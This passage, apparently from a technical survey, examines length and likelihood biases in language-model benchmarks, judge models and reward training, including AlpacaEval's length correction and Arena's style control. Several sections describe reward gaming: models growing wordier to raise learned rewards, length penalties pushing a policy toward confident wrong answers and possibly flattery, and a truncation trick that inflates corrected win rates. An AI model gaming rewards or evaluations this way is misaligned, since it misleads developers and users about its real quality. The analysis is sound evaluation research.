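Many evaluators now show the model all the options and ask it to pick one, which introduces other shortcuts. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the benchmark's multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Lin and colleagues responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They report in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that they matched the format and length of the two answers where possible.

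The answers in the new version still contain clues to which ones are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as word count and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Length contributed little, as removing the word count lowered accuracy only to 68.4%, while removing the negation count lowered it to 62.5%. According to the paper's project page, true answers tend to be slightly longer, so a summed score would slightly disadvantage them.

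Length is a much larger problem in HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers. Namjoo and colleagues report that false answers in its question-answering part average 11.2 words, while correct ones average 2.3. A summed likelihood would usually favour the correct answers simply because they are shorter. Scoring by summed likelihood can therefore make a model look less truthful on one test and more truthful on another.

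### Pairs of sentences

Some tests of social bias compare the likelihoods of two nearly identical sentences. CrowS-Pairs, released in 2020, pairs a sentence that expresses a stereotype with one that names a different group. Its score is the percentage of pairs where the model gives the stereotyping sentence the higher likelihood. The ideal score is 50%.

CrowS-Pairs was designed for masked models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Its scoring program hides each word that the two sentences in a pair share, one at a time, and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden words. It doesn't score the words that differ, so both sums cover the same words, and a long group name doesn't add extra terms that lower its sentence's score.

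Chatbots predict text from left to right, so evaluators usually compare the likelihoods of the whole sentences instead. This brings the group's name back into the score. Suppose a stereotype holds that people from Liechtenstein drive badly, and a model produces these invented numbers:

| | "Drivers from Norway are reckless." | "Drivers from Liechtenstein are reckless." |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the name | −3 | −8 |
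| Log-probability of the other words | −14 | −12 |
| Sum | −17 | −20 |
| Tokens | 6 | 9 |
| Average per token | −2.8 | −2.2 |

The model assigns a higher probability to "are reckless" after "Liechtenstein", which is the bias that the test should detect. The summed log-probability hides this bias because "Liechtenstein" is a rarer word. The per-token average reveals it, but partly by luck, because the predictable later tokens in a long name raise the average. Scoring only the words that the sentences share avoids both problems. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) also say that comparisons between sentence probabilities and human judgements should account for length and word frequency.

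StereoSet, another bias test from 2020, adds a meaningless third option to distinguish a model with no bias from one that can't tell sense from nonsense. If a model prefers a meaningful option 90% of the time and the stereotype over the anti-stereotype 60% of the time, its combined score is 90 × 40/50, or 72 out of 100. StereoSet's options can also differ in length and word frequency, so the scoring rule can affect the result here too.

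### Likelihood scores and written answers

A model's likelihood scores matter mainly if they predict what it will write. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful, both when they wrote answers and when they were scored on the likelihood they assigned to given answers. The two methods showed the same trend across models, but this doesn't show that they agree on individual answers.

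More recent papers show that a model's measured accuracy can depend on how it is tested. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, small models were trained to write the letter or label of the correct option. The same trained models were consistently less accurate when a program ranked the full answers by likelihood instead. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) had models write free answers and used another model to compare them with a reference answer. This method measured the ability to write correct answers much more accurately than multiple choice did. It also changed the rankings of leading models, whose scores dropped considerably.

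Having the model choose from visible options doesn't remove length bias either, and can reverse its direction. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked models that process images to choose the right description of a bird. They varied the length of the options:

| Options | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
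|---|---|---|
| All long | 71.2% | 65.3% |
| All short | 62.8% | 54.5% |
| Correct one short, others long | 45.2% | 54.5% |
| Correct one long, others short | 92.8% | 80.0% |

Claude and GPT-4o both did best when only the correct option was long. Part of the difference is explained by the extra detail in long descriptions. When the correct option was short and the others were long, GPT-4o scored almost 18 points lower than when all the options were short, while Claude did no worse.

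### What to report

An evaluator should state the exact scoring rule, including whether the model saw the answer options and whether any average is per token, character or byte. A metric name such as "accuracy" or "MC2" doesn't give others enough detail to repeat the test.

Reporting results under at least two scoring rules shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of rule. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), for example, reports ARC-Easy results under both the sum and the per-token average. Reporting only the best result is less useful, because taking the maximum can only raise a score and may apply a different rule to each model. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) does this with three rules.

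The evaluator should also report the average lengths of the correct and incorrect options, and the score from always choosing the shortest or the longest. If either strategy beats chance by a wide margin, the test partly measures length. Where possible, the options can all have the same number of tokens, as in *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which uses short answers such as "16-bit". The summed log-probability and the per-token average then rank the options identically, but a common phrase can still score higher than a rare one.

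## Verbosity in judged comparisons

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, so evaluators often ask a judge, either a person or another language model, which of two answers to the same request is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of AlpacaEval in which GPT-4 Turbo writes a baseline answer to each of 805 requests. A judge based on the same model then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three requests would give a win rate of 60%.

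Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses human judges instead. A visitor writes a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. A regression based on the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies DPO, turns the votes into one score per model.

A judge may prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what the user needs, or only because it looks thorough. Both count as wins, so the win rate can rise when training merely makes a model wordier, as DPO often does.

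### How much of the gain from human feedback was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model and a KL penalty, the usual method before DPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (machine-written dialogue). A group of language models judged the outputs.

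| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens per answer after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

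For the third row, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, almost all the gain came from writing longer answers. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

The length-only reward ignored content and was highest at a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. It produced nearly the same win rates as the learned reward, but a preference for longer text among the judges does not fully explain this. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target. Without the penalty, its win rate fell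 to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

They traced the growth in length mainly to the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Balancing the WebGPT preferences by length removed the correlation but also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little about quality beyond length.

Process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, have a similar bias. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by duplicating text or rewriting it verbosely, without changing the meaning, and the scores rose. To correct this, they trained a reward model together with a second network that estimates how much of each score comes from verbosity. They used the original and corrected models to select one of 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem. The corrected model's selections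 were right 49.2% of the time and averaged 313 tokens, compared with 44.8% and 556 tokens for the original. A plain length penalty shortened the selected solutions to an average of 495 tokens without changing accuracy.

### Judges that prefer longer answers

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, uses human ratings to separate length bias from real differences in quality. When people rated two answers as equal but the judge model chose one, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers considerably more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. People often preferred longer answers too. In Hindi, they judged the longer answer more relevant 85.6% of the time.

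*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the effects of filler and useful content separately. Three of its five judges preferred answers that had been expanded with filler, Claude preferred the shorter originals, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When judges compared a complete answer with a truncated version of it, every judge chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. A judge that favours longer answers in ordinary use may therefore be responding to completeness.

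The newest judges may have the opposite bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 500 pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer than the other. Earlier tests had padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalized padding looked unbiased. Padding the better answer changed all five judges' verdicts often enough to count as bias, even though they had been instructed to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, favored padding. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, since padding can make a clear answer less clear.

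*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias on pairs where the better answer is known, as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is better. A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60%, respectively, has a length bias of +20 points. Overall accuracy can hide this bias. The same judge scores 78% overall on a test where the longer answer is better in 90% of pairs.

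The paper found this problem with informativeness, which often correlates with length. Its judges were more than 65% accurate on a benchmark where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

### Judges that prefer probable text

A judge model can also favour text that it can easily predict. This differs from a preference for length, but a long, repetitive answer could benefit from both because it has a high average log-likelihood. A short stock phrase could benefit only from being predictable.

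*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared judge models with people on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The study grouped the pairs by the difference between the two answers' perplexity under the judge model. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. As the difference grew, most judge models favoured the more probable answer more strongly than people did. The comparison with people matters because more probable text is often better, so a correlation between probability and the judge's ratings would not by itself show a bias.

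The judges that Wataoka and colleagues studied favoured answers they found more probable, whether or not they had written them. That could explain why models often favour their own output, since a model usually finds its own text probable. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference, but its perplexities were unavailable, so the explanation remains untested for that model.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bias extends to answers from other models in the judge's family. They used judges and answers from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and no judge scored its own text. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Judges also assigned higher probability to answers from their own family, with an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for answers from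 other families. These figures correspond to typical token probabilities of 50% and 25%.

Adding the judge's likelihood to a regression that already controlled for length and quality reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not mean that likelihood causes 61% of the effect. A common cause could lead the judge both to assign higher likelihood to answers from its own family and to rate them as better.

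Other studies from 2026 find a smaller role for likelihood:

- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in perplexity and a judge's preference. At the same difference, the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the outputs that each judge found most probable. Self-preference remained clear on programming tasks and nearly disappeared on health questions.
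- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after allowing for quality and for how harshly each judge marks. Changing only the stated author of a text did change its score, which likelihood of the text alone can't explain.

The evidence suggests that some judges favor probable text, but not that likelihood is the main cause of self-preference. The bias is still a particular concern for likelihood rewards, because training a model to write text that is probable under its reference model could raise its win rate with a judge from the same family, even if readers see no improvement.

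### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference in their data. Once the test became a public leaderboard, models could gain far more from length than they would with human judges. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

```
log-odds of a win  =  a  +  φ · tanh( length difference / s )  +  c · d
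```

Here a is the tested model's general strength against the baseline, and φ is how strongly length affects its chance of winning. Dividing the length differences by their standard deviation, s, puts them on a common scale, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for the difficulty d of each request, and c is how much that difficulty matters for this model.

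The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To compute it, the program sets the length term to zero, converts each prediction to a probability and averages the results. Suppose a is −0.4, φ is 1, and the last term is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline then has log-odds of −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, or a 59% chance of winning, compared with 40% at equal length.

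Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or detailed.

| Model and instruction | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no instruction | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1, no instruction | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude 2.1, detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

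The correction removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from extra detail, but Claude 2.1 still gained from writing more. The correction also moved one version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places on the leaderboard.

Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena also did not yet correct its own scores for length, so agreement with it can't show that the length bias was gone.

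The main objection to controlling for length is that longer answers sometimes contain more useful content. If a model wins because it explains a necessary step that the baseline omits, the regression may attribute part of that win to length and remove it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models at equal length is a simplifying assumption. Concise answers may also deserve a lower score if they leave out something useful.

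Developers can exploit the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers close in length to the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to a corrected 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

Comparing only answers of similar length avoids having to predict results at equal length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this for medical models, keeping only pairs whose word-count ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25. One model's win rate against its starting version fell from 75.3% on all questions to 59.5% on the matched ones, and another's fell from 59.0% to 45.5%. But matching discards data, and for four models it left only 6 to 50 questions each, too few for a reliable result.

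### Style control in Arena

Arena introduced a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The regression gives each feature one weight for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model.

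Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues note that the analysis is observational. Explaining the reasoning behind an answer, for example, can make it both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the two effects.

Whether to correct human votes for length and formatting depends on the purpose of the score. If users prefer headers and long explanations, the uncorrected score better predicts which answers they will choose. The corrected score is more useful for judging whether a model's answers have better content.

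Other rankings have adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and loading time. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes how Arena's developers later extended their method to emotional tone.

Arena added new models throughout October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026, it began correcting for two more biases in some votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in a conversation. Since June, a separate ranking of AI agents has used signals such as retries as well as votes. Style corrections do not address the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which describes undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Arena.

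Researchers still use length-controlled AlpacaEval in 2026, mostly to compare training methods on small models. Its 2023 baseline is now too weak to separate the best models well. Small score differences also call for caution. In a May 2026 snapshot, Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between adjacent models in the top ten, much smaller than the 6.7-point family effect in their own experiment.

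### When a length penalty creates another problem

Another risk of correcting for length during training is that the model learns a different way to raise its reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a separate reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs per setting.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
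|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Written-answer accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error, the gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right, rose sharply at the highest penalty, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

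Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty leads a model to drop qualifications such as "I'm not certain, but" because they add tokens and because reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. They did not test this explanation directly. The results come from one small model and one reward model, and the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%.

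A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied eight models' answers to people describing personal conflicts, and found that responses siding with a user whom others had judged to be at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, their training experiment showed no significant change in how often the model gave in to pushback.

### Why an audit can miss the problem

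Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They might confirm that the reward no longer rises with length and that the reward model still ranks most pairs correctly. But training changes the answers the language model writes, and the correction has to work on these new answers, which are called the policy-induced distribution.

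The earlier formula for the optimal policy shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a reference model gives a careful, correct answer of 200 tokens 90% of the time and a confident, wrong answer of 150 tokens 10% of the time. The reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. A penalty of 0.3 per 100 tokens changes the scores to 0.40 and 0.45. With β at 0.02, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer less than 0.1% of the time without the penalty and about 58% of the time with it. If the audit contains few pairs like this one, the penalty will hardly change the reward model's accuracy on the audit.

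A larger or more varied audit can't solve this in general. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward, correction and audit data can lead to success with one reference model and to bias substitution with another. Every score computed from the audit is the same in both cases, even a score that uses the true quality of each answer. A developer can tell the cases apart by measuring quality and side effects on the trained models' own answers, but this catches only the side effects the developer thought to measure.

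They also re-tested a published correction that removes the overall relationship between reward and length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Training involves choosing between answers to the same request, so the lower overall correlation was misleading.

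None of the 30 published mitigations that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another, though the methods may still work. Five showed a drop in quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained model's results, but their papers did not report the side effects that needed checking. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure the trained model's quality.

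### Testing a likelihood-based reward

A test of a likelihood-based reward should therefore examine what the trained model writes. It should compare the starting model, a model trained with the likelihood reward, and a control trained the same way without that reward. If the reward includes a length correction, a fourth model should be trained without it. Several runs of each show how much the results vary by chance, and repeating the test with a reference model from another family shows whether the results depend on the starting model.

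All the models then answer the same new requests, some open-ended and some with checkable answers, under the same sampling settings and length limit. The evaluator can make these measurements before, during and after training:

| Measurement | How to make it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length distribution | Median, shortest and longest 5%, share empty, share at the limit | Answers that stop early or never stop |
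| Repetition | Share of distinct two-token sequences in the first 200 tokens | Loops that raise the average log-likelihood |
| Accuracy | Written answers as well as multiple choice | A higher reward without better answers |
| Expressed confidence | A stated probability for each answer, compared with accuracy | Overconfidence |
| Matched win rate | Judged pairs with a word ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 | Wins that come only from length |

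Average length alone doesn't show how much lengths vary. A model that writes one token for half of its requests and 1,000 for the other half has almost the same average as one that always writes 500. Repetition should be measured over a fixed number of tokens because longer texts naturally repeat more word pairs. Answers too short for that measurement should still be included in the length results, so that a collapse towards empty output remains visible.

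Judges should see each pair of answers in both orders. At least one judge should come from a different model family than the reference model, and people should rate a sample to check the judges. Where possible, the evaluator should also record the probability each judge assigns to the answers. If the trained model wins only with judges that assign its answers unusually high probability, the gain may reflect familiarity rather than quality.

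Evaluators should report the number of matched pairs with the win rate because it affects the standard error, which is about 2 percentage points with 500 independent pairs and about 7 with 50. If training has changed the length of nearly every answer, too few pairs will match in length. The evaluator can then ask both models for answers of a given length, though this tests how they write under that instruction rather than how they normally write.

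The type of reward determines what else to check. For a known-answer reward, evaluators should measure the length of the reasoning separately and use an accuracy test that accepts correct answers in other wordings. For a log-ratio reward, they should calculate the correlation between reward and length from the trained model's own samples, comparing only samples that answer the same request.

Before a full training run, a developer can draw 32 answers per request from the starting model and keep the one with the highest reward. If the chosen answers are much shorter, more repetitive or less accurate than the average sample, training will probably push the model the same way. A good result is less informative, because a rare bad answer can easily be absent from so few samples.
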